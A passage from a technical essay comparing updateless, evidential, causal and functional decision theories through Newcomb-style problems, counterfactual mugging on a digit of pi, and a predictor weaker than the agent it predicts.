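If UDT only applies EDT's criterion to policies, the two theories might not conflict. EDT would identify the best act and UDT the best policy, and one could accept both answers. Demski discusses this view in *Coherent care* (2026). He attributes it to Daniel Herrmann and compares it with a suggestion by the philosopher William MacAskill, whose "global" version of CDT judges acts and, separately, what sort of agent it is best to be.

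Demski argues against this reconciliation by distinguishing two things that people call a decision problem. A decision-point is an agent's beliefs, preferences and available actions at one moment. A decision problem, in his sense, takes a complete decision procedure, calls it at one or more decision-points, and returns an outcome with a utility. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem may call the procedure twice, once when the predictor imagines the agent seeing a full box and once when the agent sees the real one.

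An adviser who considers only the moment when both boxes are full recommends taking both. If a designer builds a procedure that follows this advice, it earns far less on average than one that leaves the $1,000 behind. So if we judge procedures by their average result, EDT and UDT give different answers to the same question, and EDT's is worse.

This argument depends on what counts as a fair problem. Demski requires an agent's expectations to match what happens when someone puts its procedure into the problem, since it is unfair to mislead an agent and then blame it for its choice. One version of this requirement lets the predictor consider what the agent would do on seeing a full box, even if that box never appears. A stricter version also requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate within the scenario the predictor imagines, so the agent could conclude only that it sees what appears to be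 a full box. The stricter version favours updateful theories. Demski leans towards the first because he thinks it covers more cases, but he can imagine concluding that the two are equally expressive.

He also argues that, because of what an agent is, its decisions should not work against each other, just as the parts of an animal serve shared purposes. Advice fails this test if it does well at one decision-point by spoiling the agent's prospects at another. However, the test doesn't always require an updateless choice. Demski allows that an agent may care only about the real world, whichever one that turns out to be, and such an agent could reasonably refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

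UDT does better on average, but it needs a prior as an extra input. CDT and EDT can make a recommendation from the beliefs at a decision-point (plus causal information, in the case of CDT). According to Demski, one of UDT's main philosophical questions is which mathematical truths the prior should already contain. Policy selection settles that question by setting a cut-off.

None of these arguments favours conditioning over intervening, although the debate starts from the idea that UDT is EDT for policies. Demski's test replaces one procedure with another everywhere the problem calls the first, which is closer to FDT's supposition than to learning a piece of news. A designer can score agents this way from outside even when each agent can use only conditional probabilities to estimate its own score.

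### An attempt to define the logical intervention

FDT's defenders need to say how an agent could carry out its supposition. *Operationalizing FDT*, a forum post from 2026, attempts this using Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds the agent stranded in the desert and will take it to town only if she predicts that it will pay her on arrival. The rescue is worth 1,000 to the agent and the payment costs 1. If the agent supposes that its algorithm pays, it gets 999, and if it supposes that its algorithm refuses, it gets 0. But the agent is already in town when it has to decide.

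With ordinary causation, the do operator cuts the links leading into the action and then conditions on the action. Everything downstream lies in the future, so the agent has observed none of it. In a graph of logical dependence, however, "my algorithm pays" lies upstream of "I am in town", which the agent has observed. If the operator leaves that observation in place, refusing looks better by 1. The author therefore considers an operator that also forgets downstream observations, which gives four combinations:

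| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut links into the decision | refuses to pay | pays (the author's proposal for FDT) |
| Leave those links alone | refuses to pay (ordinary EDT) | pays (a forgetful variant of EDT) |

In this example, the agent pays because it forgets, whether or not it cuts any links. The author finds it unclear which of the two paying versions is better. In a kind of blackmail where paying correlates with escaping a disaster but does nothing to prevent it, the version that cuts links refuses to pay, while the forgetful variant of EDT pays.

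The operator also needs a graph showing which logical facts cause which others. The author thinks that some logical facts do cause others in a recognisable sense. For instance, "my algorithm takes one box" causes "the predictor fills the box", and not the reverse. To build the graph, the agent starts from an intuitive guess and checks it against the agent's own probabilities. If A affects C only through B in the graph, for example, then A and C should be independent once the agent knows B. The agent revises the graph until it fits the probabilities.

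An agent that already knows A, B and C can't run this check, because facts with probability 0 or 1 show no dependence on anything. One remedy is to rewind the agent's beliefs to before it knew these facts, perhaps by using an earlier day of a logical inductor. Another is to count two facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share structure. A commenter objected that this would detect only positive dependence, since having a proof of one fact can't make another harder to prove.

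Even good probabilities may not determine which way an arrow points. The author hopes that the many other dependencies in a realistic graph would usually determine the direction, but admits that a proper formal theory would have to eliminate the initial guess.

If the agent rewinds a logical inductor, this version of FDT relies on the same early ignorance as Demski's scheme. Like that scheme, it finishes by conditioning on the decision, but it adds a graph that specifies which links to cut first. The operator doesn't replace the early stage, either. The author still expects an FDT agent to need a separate commitment to logical updatelessness before it would pay in a counterfactual mugging about a mathematical fact.

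The author argues on philosophical grounds against settling for a very updateless form of EDT, because a decision theory should recommend the right act for the right reason. If someone refuses to pay a blackmailer because paying would change nothing, a theory that recommends refusing because of an earlier commitment does not capture her reason. However, the author is unsure whether their own intuitions are evidential or favour logical causation.

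### Doing without logical counterfactuals

Jessica Taylor rejects the logical supposition altogether. In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, she points out that nobody has given a good account of it and doubts that anyone could, because reasoning about a contradictory world will eventually run into the contradiction.

Her first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, which denies that there are facts about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. The agent is just uncertain what it will do and believes it controls its action. It might compare actions by working out what must follow if it takes each one, using the material conditional, which makes "if A then B" true whenever A is false.

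A reply to the post warns that such conditionals give wrong results when an agent uses them to evaluate policies. Suppose bad news has a probability of 50%, and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it would dance on hearing it. The conditional "if the news is bad, I dance" is true if the news is good or the agent dances, which has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505. Given that the conditional is true, the probability of good news is 0.5 / 0.505, or about 99%. Planning to dance at bad news would therefore seem to prevent bad news.

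Demski's algorithm avoids this mistake by conditioning on the policy itself. Learning that the agent's program returns "dance" when given bad news need not make bad news less likely. But the commenter thinks this abandons nonrealism, because it assumes there is a fact about what the agent would do on hearing news that may never come. Taylor replies that, for sensory inputs, this is an ordinary fact about what a program returns and doesn't require a contradictory world. If the commenter is right, even an evidential ranking of policies requires a little counterfactual structure.

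Taylor's second alternative, policy-dependent source code, changes the program instead of its output. An agent whose code turns left imagines turning right by imagining that it has different code. This is consistent, but different code implies that the programmers wrote something different, which implies still earlier differences, and so on. The commenter objected that the most plausible world with such code might be very strange. Suppose turning left has always paid $10 and turning right would pay $5. An agent that turns right anyway may belong to a world where turning right pays $100, and the real agent would then turn right for a bad reason.

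Taylor replied that it is stranger still to suppose that a perfect maximiser of some goal turns right when turning left plainly serves that goal better, and that it is more natural to infer that the agent is not such a maximiser. She expects policy-dependent source code, her second alternative to FDT's counterfactuals, to have much in common with EDT, because both treat what sort of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy. Her first alternative also comes close to EDT if the agent uses conditional probabilities instead of material conditionals.

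### Six theories in one scheme

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) puts these options into a common notation. Its graphs give each ordinary variable, such as an act or a prediction, a parent that represents the rule producing it. Write D for the agent's act and R for its decision rule, which is the same as its policy when there is only one decision. An updateful theory selects D and conditions on the observation, while an updateless one selects R without conditioning on the observation. Selecting R alone would not make a theory updateless, since an agent that has already conditioned on seeing a full box knows that the box is full whichever rule it considers.

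The second distinction is between conditioning, intervening in a physical graph, and intervening in a logical graph. It matters most in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where two agents with the same source code each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A physical intervention on R changes how the code compiles in only one agent, while a logical intervention changes how it compiles everywhere, including in the twin.

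MacDermott and colleagues derive the following formulas and verdicts:

| Theory | Ranks options by | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E(V ∣ D, Obs) | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | E(V ∣ do(D), Obs), physical graph | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | E(V ∣ do(D), Obs), logical graph | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
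| Updateless EDT | E(V ∣ R) | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E(V ∣ do(R)), physical graph | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | E(V ∣ do(R)), logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

Every decision rule chooses differently in the transparent-box problem once it is made updateless, so FDT's success there does not support logical counterfactuals. In the twin problem, updateless CDT chooses differently from updateless EDT and FDT. Updateless EDT and FDT agree on all three problems, and the authors think they differ only in cases that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as one in which a hidden condition causes both smoking and cancer. They conclude that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

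Updateless CDT, or policy-level CDT, takes one box in this scheme because the graph has an arrow from the agent's rule to the prediction. The arrow is reasonable if the predictor inspects a rule that the agent already has. If the predictor has instead run the early-stage computation beforehand, as in the case with the bit b, she is like the twin, and updateless CDT takes both boxes.

The theories also differ in what an agent must learn to use them. To use EDT, an agent can watch similar agents and record what they observed, what they did and how well they fared. CDT needs an experiment that assigns acts at random, in a way no predictor could foresee, and updateless CDT needs one that assigns whole decision rules. MacDermott and colleagues know of no procedure for FDT, even in principle, because no formal theory explains how to learn from observation what a logical intervention would do. This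 difference is the most practical reason to fill the open choice with EDT.

Scott Garrabrant, lead author of *Logical Induction*, has a similar scheme with a third distinction, between choosing only for oneself here and now and choosing for all similar agents in such situations. MacDermott and colleagues drop this distinction for evidential theories because evidence about one's own choice is also evidence about the choices of similar agents, and vice versa. An evidential agent can therefore account for its copies without a theory of which computations count as its own.

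### How far "effectively EDT" goes

The label fits Demski's algorithm, but exploration complicates the classification. The agent chooses at random in exploration rounds, and these are the only rounds in which it follows a policy it doesn't favour. Its estimates for such policies therefore come from something close to the experiment that updateless CDT requires. A hidden factor that inclines the agent towards one policy in ordinary rounds doesn't affect a random draw, so the correlation between that factor and the policy can drop out of the estimate. A predictor who runs the computation for long enough can still foresee the draw, so the link between policy and prediction remains. In practice, the algorithm may therefore rely on fewer accidental correlations than its formula suggests.

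The evidential label is disputed for UDT in general. MacDermott and colleagues note that Dai intended an evidential theory, but they prefer to read UDT as logical-causal because it seems to disagree with updateless EDT about the smoking case. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* treats the version of UDT with logical counterfactuals as standard and argues for switching to conditional probabilities. (It calls the standard version "UCDT", which MacDermott and colleagues use to mean CDT with a physical graph.) The label may matter less in some settings. *CDT=EDT=UDT* proposed that CDT and EDT each match UDT 1.0 when paired with a suitable theory of self-location, though a later correction withdrew the exact equality.

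The claim that a logically updateless agent has to use EDT is much stronger, and the arguments so far don't establish it. The older method in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* uses trusted axioms to compare strategies without conditioning on any strategy. An early stage that had a graph could also intervene on policies while using the same prices as an evidential one. But somebody has to supply the axioms or the graph, and Demski argues that an agent inside the problem has no neutral way to get such extra structure.

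Taylor's objection is more fundamental, but it applies only to logical counterfactuals. Updateless CDT imagines intervening on a physical process from outside, which doesn't require supposing that a false mathematical statement is true. An agent can learn the effects of such interventions by experiment, at least where predictors can't foresee them. But in the twin prisoner's dilemma, two updateless CDT agents defect, and both end up worse off than two updateless EDT agents would.

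## A bet on a digit of pi

CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging once they know how the coin fell. In a mathematical version of the bet, a digit of pi replaces the coin. An early stage can give the digit a 50% chance of being odd, and the late stage can calculate it. Whether the agent pays then depends partly on the choice rule.

### From the coin to the digit

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) presented the coin version on LessWrong, with the same stakes as Dai's example. If the coin lands one way, the predictor, whom Nesov calls Omega, asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicts the agent would have paid.

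An agent that knew about the game in advance could sign a contract that fined it $1,000 for refusing. Nesov rules this out, because the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. The agent will also never meet Omega again. If the game repeated and paying now made a later prize more likely, even causal reasoning would seem to favour paying, as LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* points out.

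Nesov replaced the coin with a distant digit of pi in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, she gives the agent $1,000 (the smaller prize that Soto uses), provided the agent would have paid had the digit been even.

That last condition is hard to interpret, since an odd digit could not have been even. If the predictor just ran a copy of the agent's program, the copy would calculate the digit and find that it is odd. An agent with the policy "pay if the digit is odd, refuse if it is even" would then pass every test, never lose money, and average $500 a bet. Nesov's predictor prevents this by replacing the copy's parity calculation with the answer "even" and then checking whether the copy pays.

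A commenter asked how the predictor would do this if the bet were about whether 0 is odd, and concluded that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if mathematics were different. But there is one to what it would do if told that the digit was even, because one can run it on that message. Demski's algorithm makes this fairly easy. The chosen policy takes the late price list as its input, so the predictor can give it a list in which "the digit is even" costs nearly a dollar, without having to change the early stage.

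Another version, from a comment on *Doubts about Updatelessness*, needs no false inputs. Before anyone can calculate the digit, the predictor sets the chance of a prize equal to her probability that the agent will pay if the digit turns out to require payment. Both parities still look possible to her, so she can make an ordinary forecast.

### What the early stage calculates

Let c be the early stage's probability, or credence, that the digit is even, which is the losing parity. If the copy always does what the agent does, the two policies are worth:

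Pay when asked: 1,000(1 − c) − 100c = 1,000 − 1,100c dollars

Refuse: 0

At c = 1/2, paying is worth $450. An evidential early stage chooses to pay whenever c is below 10/11, or about 91%, so it would still agree to pay after finding evidence that makes an even digit 90% likely. Demski concludes that policy selection learns to pay if the digit is too hard to calculate by the cut-off.

The predictor might have looked for an even digit before proposing the bet. If she did so with probability k, and otherwise picked at random, then c = (1 + k)/2, and the agent should still pay as long as k is below 9/11. To address this suspicion, Soto suggests that the predictor ask the agent for a random number before it knows the game, and use that number to pick the digit.

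*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argues that a probability about arithmetic should count in the same way as one about a coin. Its example is an AI that writes a program to face the bet later. The program will have time to calculate the digit, but the AI doesn't. The AI only has to decide whether the program pays when asked, and deciding that it does amounts to accepting a bet that wins on odd and loses on even. If the AI is willing to bet on digits of pi at all, it should take this bet.

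The program will then pay despite having a proof that the digit is even. The post compares the program's situation to being asked to pay up "because 2+2=4". It describes this conclusion as startling but identifies no clear way to avoid it.

### The same bet under three choice rules

We now keep c at 1/2 and change only the choice rule. In the LessWrong article on updateless decision theory, the predictor makes her prediction by scanning the agent in detail and later running the scan as a simulation. A causal rule's choice depends on when she makes the scan.

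If she scans the agent after the early stage has chosen, the choice causes what the copy does. A causal early stage then gets the same $450 for paying, so it pays. If the copy already exists, the choice has no effect on it. Let r be the probability that the copy pays:

Pay when asked: 500r − 50 dollars

Refuse: 500r dollars

Refusing is better by $50 whatever r is, even though the agent doesn't yet know the digit. The copy contains the same early stage with the same causal rule, so it also refuses, and the agent never wins the $1,000. Moving the cut-off earlier helps only if it puts the choice before the scan. If the predictor scanned the agent before the agent began to calculate, no cut-off is early enough.

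A functional rule values paying at $450 in both cases, because its supposition also covers a copy that already exists. This requires the agent to treat the copy as the same function, which is less obvious when the predictor has altered the copy. If she has changed only the late prices, the early stage inside the copy is still the same computation. If she has rewritten the early stage too, applying the rule requires a criterion for how much rewriting makes it a different function.

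The evidential rule requires a correlation between the agent's policy and whether the copy pays, but not a causal link or a shared function. As in Dai's coin example, let p and q be the probabilities that the copy pays, given that the agent's policy is to pay or to refuse, respectively. With the smaller prize and c = 1/2, the agent pays if p exceeds q by more than 0.1. The $450 figure assumes that p = 1 and q = 0. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, paying is still better by $350, but the threshold for c falls from 10/11 to 8/9.

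LessWrong calls the correlation a "questionable assumption", since EDT does not require the agent to believe in it. Problem descriptions usually just include it. An early stage could lack it because its prices do not yet reflect how the predictor works. It could also have already learned what the copy does, so that its own choice gives it no further evidence. Either way p equals q, and the evidential agent refuses for the same $50 as the causal one.

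The table gives the value of paying minus the value of refusing, at c = 1/2:

| Choice rule | Copy made after the choice, always matches | Copy already exists, always matches | Copy already exists, early prices show no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | +$450 | +$450 | −$50 |
| Causal | +$450 | −$50 | −$50 |
| Functional, if it treats the copy as the same function | +$450 | +$450 | +$450 |

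In the last column, the functional agent pays because someone has told it that the copy runs its function. An evidential agent would have to learn this from its prices. But a functional early stage refuses to pay if the predictor never models the agent and instead relies on a survey of agents from the same workshop, which nearly always behave alike. It sees no copy of its computation, so it holds the forecast fixed. An evidential early stage that knows about the survey pays.

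### If the agent might be the copy

So far the agent has assumed that it is the original, but if the simulation is good enough, the copy has the same evidence and would assume the same thing. According to LessWrong, CDT and EDT can both agree with updateless decision theory if the agent allows that it may be the simulation.

Suppose a causal agent has just heard the request for $100, and the predictor runs a single copy of the agent, and only if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, the agent is the original, and paying costs $100. If the digit is odd, the agent is the copy, and paying causes the predictor to give the original $1,000. If the agent cares about the original's money and assigns probability c to the digit being even, paying is worth 1,000(1 − c) − 100c dollars. The evidential early stage used the same formula and had the same threshold of 10/11.

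The agent may object that it has checked the digit and knows it is even. Dai raised this in a comment on Nesov's post about the digit. If the predictor alters the copy's code, an agent whose calculation returns the losing parity can't tell whether the digit really has that parity or the predictor changed the calculation, so it should act as if it doesn't know. Dai liked this reading because it only requires the agent to be unsure of the digit's parity, and never to believe that a mathematical truth could have been otherwise.

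An early stage that uses causal decision theory can have the same doubt. If it assigns probability t to running inside the copy, paying gains $1,000 with probability t and loses $100 with probability at most 1 − t, since the original loses money only when the digit is even. It therefore pays if t is above 1/11, and possibly at lower values.

This is a fragile way to get a causal agent to pay. A predictor that proves what the agent will do by reading its code may never run a copy that could wonder whether it is one. Even a copy has no reason to pay on the original's behalf if it cares only about money it will receive. The probability of being a copy can also depend on how many copies the predictor runs, which has no bearing on whether the bet was a good one.

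### Are such bets too rare to matter?

A commenter on Nesov's original post proposed a rival to Omega, called No-mega, who rewards agents that would have refused to pay Omega. With a prize ten times the payment, as here, another commenter calculated that paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below 9/29, or about 31%. Once Omega has appeared, an updateful agent can ignore No-mega, but an updateless agent still has to weigh the two by its early beliefs. At an early stage, it may have little idea which is more common.

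A commenter on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposed a simpler rule, that the agent should be updateless about its observations but update on its calculations. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it could still cooperate in the predictor problems that seem likely to come up. It would lose bets on digits of pi, but the commenter saw no reason to expect many of them. An agent that did expect one could commit itself some other way, for instance by building a different agent.

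In reply, Soto follows the philosopher W. V. Quine in doubting that there is a sharp line between what an agent observes and what it calculates, though he grants that this may not matter in practice. He also doubts that every other agent would follow the proposed rule, because some could gain by committing themselves before they had thought much. He adds that an agent that built another agent would have to choose that commitment while it still knew very little, so it might choose badly.

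Soto's main reply to the objection that such bets are rare is that bargaining can have the same structure. A negotiator who works out what the other side will do, and then gives the best response, lets the other side exploit that response. The negotiator might have done better with a policy chosen before working this out. The commenter answered that Soto's illustration, in which both sides rush to commit, seemed to show logical updatelessness causing terrible decisions, and asked for a case where it helps.

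Everyday examples don't quite meet that request. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* compares its own problem about the hidden bit b to poker and keeping secrets. Someone with no secret may accept a small social disadvantage to behave as she would if she had one. But a hand of cards and a secret are things a person observes, so an agent that updated on its calculations but not on its observations could handle both.

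Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) comes closer. One agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. If the millionth digit of pi is odd, the paperclip agent controls a universe that can produce 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If it is even, the staple agent controls a universe that can produce 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. Before either has calculated the digit, both would gain by agreeing that whoever gets control will hand it to the other. The paperclip agent would exchange a 50% chance of 10¹⁰ paperclips for a 50% chance of 10²⁰. The paperclip agent then calculates that the digit is odd, and the staple agent asks for the universe.

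One commenter argued that the paperclip agent should keep it, because both sides can calculate the digit and the loser has nothing left to offer. After a long exchange, the commenter no longer knew which decision was right. In Dai's more practical case, two people building an AI together must decide how much weight to give each person's goals. They can fix the weights now, or let the AI bargain on their behalf once it knows more about what each could get.

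If the two agents in Dai's story can sign a binding contract before they calculate the digit, an early stage will sign it under causal, functional or evidential decision theory. Without a contract, a causal early stage refuses, because its willingness to hand over control doesn't cause its rival to be willing. A functional early stage agrees if it counts the rival as running the same function, which is doubtful for an agent with different goals. An evidential early stage agrees if its own willingness raises the probability of the rival's by more than one in ten billion, because the possible gain is so large.

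## A predictor weaker than the agent it predicts

In the bet on a digit of pi, the agent loses money by learning an answer too soon. The AI researcher Gary Drescher found a version of Newcomb's problem, called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the harmful answer to learn is the prediction. The boxes hold the usual amounts, and the predictor fills the large one if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. She has too little computing power to simulate the agent in detail, so she relies on a general understanding of its decision theory and of how much it can compute. The agent, however, can simulate her completely and work out whether the large box is full before it chooses.

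### Why the late stage takes both boxes

Suppose the agent finishes all its calculations and then conditions on each act. Since it has simulated the predictor, its probability that the large box is full is either 0 or 1, and conditioning on an act can't change that. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both, as a CDT agent would, although it uses EDT. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation, because she knows that the agent will calculate her forecast before it conditions, and the argument above takes only a few lines. So she leaves the large box empty, the agent correctly calculates this, and it gets $1,000. An evidential agent too slow to simulate her would still have seen its choice as evidence about the box, and would probably have gotten $1,000,000.

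Being updateless about observations doesn't help, because nobody shows the agent the contents of the box. It learns them by calculating.

Demski explains that in versions where both parties reason by formal proof, the agent has more computing time but the predictor has stronger axioms. The predictor can then prove what the agent will do, while the agent can find out what the predictor does by running her program. With logical inductors, the only difference that matters is how long each party runs, because an inductor with enough time learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems.

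### Three running times

In the inductor version, the predictor runs only to day g(n), where g(n) is smaller than n. If g(n) is the square root of n and f(n) is again the base-2 logarithm, then on problem 1,000,000 the predictor runs for 1,000 days, the early stage for 19, and the late stage for a million.

The predictor may make mistakes at first. But if the agent settles into always taking one box or always taking both, the predictor eventually gets every prediction right. Demski argues that policy selection does well as long as f(n) is small enough relative to g(n), because the predictor can then simulate the choice of policy and respond to it.

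Suppose the early prices put the chance of a full box at 0.95 if the agent's policy is to take one box, and at 0.05 if its policy is to take both. The policies are worth:

One box: 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000

Both boxes: 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000

The early stage chooses one box. It would make the same choice even if the prices were much less informative. Let u be the probability that the box is full given that the agent takes one box, and v the probability given that it takes both. Taking one box is better whenever u − v exceeds 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

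The late stage then calculates that the box is full and that taking both boxes would add $1,000, but the policy takes one box anyway. The early stage could instead have chosen the policy "take whichever option looks best under P(n)". This would usually be a good way to use later calculations, but here it repeats the late stage's mistake of taking both boxes, and the predictor can foresee that from the policy's form. A subtler policy is to take one box if the late prices show that the box is full and both if they show that it is empty. Either forecast would then turn out to be right, so the predictor would have no reason to prefer the favourable one, which makes the unconditional policy safer.

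The gap between f(n) and g(n) also explains how the early prices could include figures like 0.95 and 0.05. If the predictor has time to foresee the agent's exploration, she fills the box when the agent explores by taking one box and leaves it empty when the agent explores by taking both. The inductor can learn the connection from these results. If g(n) were smaller than f(n), the predictor could not foresee the exploration, so what she put in the box would not depend on the policy tried. The early stage would also have time to simulate her. Either fact alone would make u equal v, and the agent would take both boxes.

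f(n) must be far enough below g(n) for the predictor to reproduce the early prices, compare the policies and work out what the winning one does within her time limit. The early prices might also reveal her forecast through some shortcut before the agent could simulate her in full.

Making f(n) very small brings back the problem of poorly informed prices. Stuart Armstrong asked in a comment whether the agent could look for decision problems of this kind at the very start and immediately decide how to handle them. Demski replied that an inductor's initial beliefs aren't good enough to recognise such problems. At the early stage, the agent must understand roughly how the predictor works without knowing what she concluded.

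An agent that reasons only by formal proof may have no suitable time to decide. It would have to decide late enough to have proved that the predictor's proofs are reliable, but early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent decides. An inductor has a better chance of finding such a time because it can learn from experience to trust the predictor before anyone has proved that the predictor is reliable.

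### Thresholds and partial filling

Demski considers two ways for an uncertain predictor to fill the large box. One is to put in the full $1,000,000 if she assigns a probability of at least 95% to the agent taking one box. If the agent takes one box just over 95% of the time, the large box is always full, and the agent also gets the $1,000 in almost 5% of cases. Its average is just under $1,000,050, slightly more than it would get by always taking one box. The agent must randomise in a way that the predictor cannot foresee, for example by using late prices that she has no time to compute. Otherwise she would leave the large box empty in the rounds where the agent was going to take both.

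She could also fill the box in proportion to her confidence. Let q be the probability that the agent takes one box, and suppose her estimate of q is accurate. The agent's expected winnings are:

$1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − q) = $1,000 + $999,000q

The total is highest when q = 1, so the agent always takes one box. Each percentage point of two-boxing would add $10 on average and remove $10,000 from the large box. A late stage that has already calculated the amount in the box would still take both boxes, since its choice is no longer evidence about that amount.

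### Making oneself easy to predict

The early choice keeps the agent ignorant and also gives the predictor a calculation short enough to follow. Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, suggests that a powerful agent should decide before it has used enough steps to simulate the predictor, since this may let the predictor work out the agent's decision with her limited resources.

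In Nesov's proposal, the predictor tries to prove that the agent takes one box, and forecasts two boxes if she fails. The agent adopts the rule that if it discovers within its first M steps of reasoning that she has forecast one box, it takes both. If her proofs are sound, the agent cannot discover this within those steps, because it would then take both boxes and make a proved forecast false. It may still be able to prove that if it takes one box, she will have forecast one box. If it does, it acts on that proof immediately.

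Wei Dai objected that the agent could always prove what the predictor says by writing out every step of her computation, and he didn't see how the rule could prevent this. Nesov answered that M is very small compared with what the agent could do, so the agent decides before reaching a proof that long. Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to keep unpredictable. Nesov thought it might do so for all sorts of facts, provided it could still predict them given a particular choice of its own. He suggested that this combination might be what it means to control an event. The early prices in the worked example have the same feature. If the two policies are equally likely beforehand, the box has a 50% chance of being full, but a 95% or 5% chance given the policy.

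This was a sketch, and Nesov listed a formal proof that both sides settle on one box among the open problems.

A simple choice helps the predictor only if she can confirm that it comes from the agent and will determine what the agent does. Otherwise an agent could announce that it will take one box, then think for longer and take both. In Demski's scheme she can check this by reading the code, which applies the early policy to the late prices and doesn't let the late stage replace that policy. If a programmer could change the code after she had read it, her calculation of the early choice would be a much less reliable guide to what the agent will do.

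The agent's reward in this problem depends on how it thinks, which one might call unfair. Two agents might both take one box, one by a short rule and the other after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow, and only the first might find the box full. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives an extreme example, the "mind police", in which a powerful being destroys any agent that it judges to be using a certain decision theory. No policy can help an agent that uses that theory. Drescher's predictor, like Newcomb's, has no preference among theories. Her limits do favour agents that are easy to understand, but an agent can make itself easier to understand by deciding early.

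### What a causal rule would do

A causal early stage takes one box if it models the forecast as an effect of its policy. That model would be reasonable if the predictor examined the policy after the early stage had chosen it. If the predictor responds as reliably as in the worked example, the agent gets the same totals of $950,000 and $51,000.

But she may have run the early-stage calculation herself before the agent began. In that case the agent holds her forecast fixed and takes both boxes, as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, even though it has chosen early and doesn't know what she forecast. She can predict this agent just as easily, and she predicts that it will take both boxes.

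As in the bet on the digit, a causal agent might choose differently if it could be the copy. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues for taking one box on these grounds when the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) calculates the advantage for an agent that gives itself a 50% chance of being the simulation:

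0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

At these stakes, a chance of just over 1 in 1,001 would be enough, provided the agent cares about the money the real agent receives.

An early stage of the agent can use this reasoning if the predictor can run that stage in full, but a late stage that has simulated the predictor can't, because the predictor could not have run anything that long. Drescher's original predictor doesn't simulate any stage in detail. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* suggests that even then the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction, as though the agent might be something in the predictor's mind. This assumes much more than that the agent might be a working copy.

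### What a functional rule would do

A functional agent needs a model in which the predictor's short calculation depends on the agent's own decision function. If the predictor runs a complete copy of the agent's early stage, the connection is straightforward, since both calculate S(m). But if she reasons only that "agents of this design usually take both boxes", she has not computed the agent's function.

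*Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses the idea that an agent should treat exact copies of itself as fully under its "logical control", but that this control drops off sharply for approximate models of the agent or agents that are merely similar. How this would work remains an open question. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people, at least, have some ability to notice when others are predicting them.

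In this problem, even weak control over the forecast would be enough for the functional agent to take one box. It does so if supposing "one box" instead of "both boxes" raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.001. The evidential agent has the same threshold, but it can get its probabilities from the observed correlation between forecasts and policies. The functional agent has to decide how much of that correlation counts as dependence on its function.

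With a suitable model, a functional agent could even succeed at the late stage. It would have to let its supposition overrule its own simulation of the predictor, so that "my function takes both boxes" implies an empty box even after it has calculated that the box is full. The table shows what each kind of agent takes, depending on when it chooses:

| Choice rule | After calculating the forecast | Before anyone could infer the forecast from the early prices |
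|---|---|---|
| Evidential | both boxes | one box, if the prices link policy and forecast |
| Causal, forecast held fixed | both boxes | both boxes |
| Causal, forecast an effect of the policy | both boxes | one box |
| Functional, forecast depends on the agent's function | one box, if the supposition overrules the calculation | one box |

An evidential agent therefore does better only because it chooses early, since its rule is the same in both columns. A causal agent also needs the predictor to respond to its policy. A functional agent can value one-boxing correctly without an early stage, but it may still need one to be predictable. If its reasoning is too long for the predictor to follow, she may leave the box empty even if the agent is willing to take only one box.

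### Planting flowers

Demski describes a similar problem in which the prediction determines whether the agent exists. A creator wants an agent that will plant flowers but gives it an arbitrary utility function. The creator examines the agent's code carefully and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant them. Planting flowers lowers the agent's utility, but by less than never having existed would.

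Suppose existing is worth 100 to the agent, never existing is worth 0, and planting reduces the agent's payoff by 10. If the creator's examination is reliable, the policy of planting is worth 90 and refusing is worth 0. An evidential early stage that doesn't yet know whether the creator will run the agent therefore chooses to plant. If it already knows that it exists, it compares 90 with 100 and refuses. The creator can foresee the refusal and so never runs the agent.

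An early stage that uses causal decision theory also refuses if the creator examined the code before that stage ran, because its choice can't cause a decision that has already been made. An early stage that uses functional decision theory plants if it regards the creator's examination as depending on its function.

A smaller f(n) may not be enough to keep the agent ignorant of its own existence. If the whole problem is inside U(n), the utility calculation also has to cover worlds where the creator never runs the agent, and the early stage can be unsure which kind of world it is in. But a designer might reasonably give the inductor sensory data or axioms about the agent. Before it was ready to choose any policy, the inductor could then infer that the agent exists. An evidential early stage would then refuse to plant, and a functional one would plant only if supposing that it refuses could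 overturn its knowledge that it exists.

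## A near-copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a rival in Chicken

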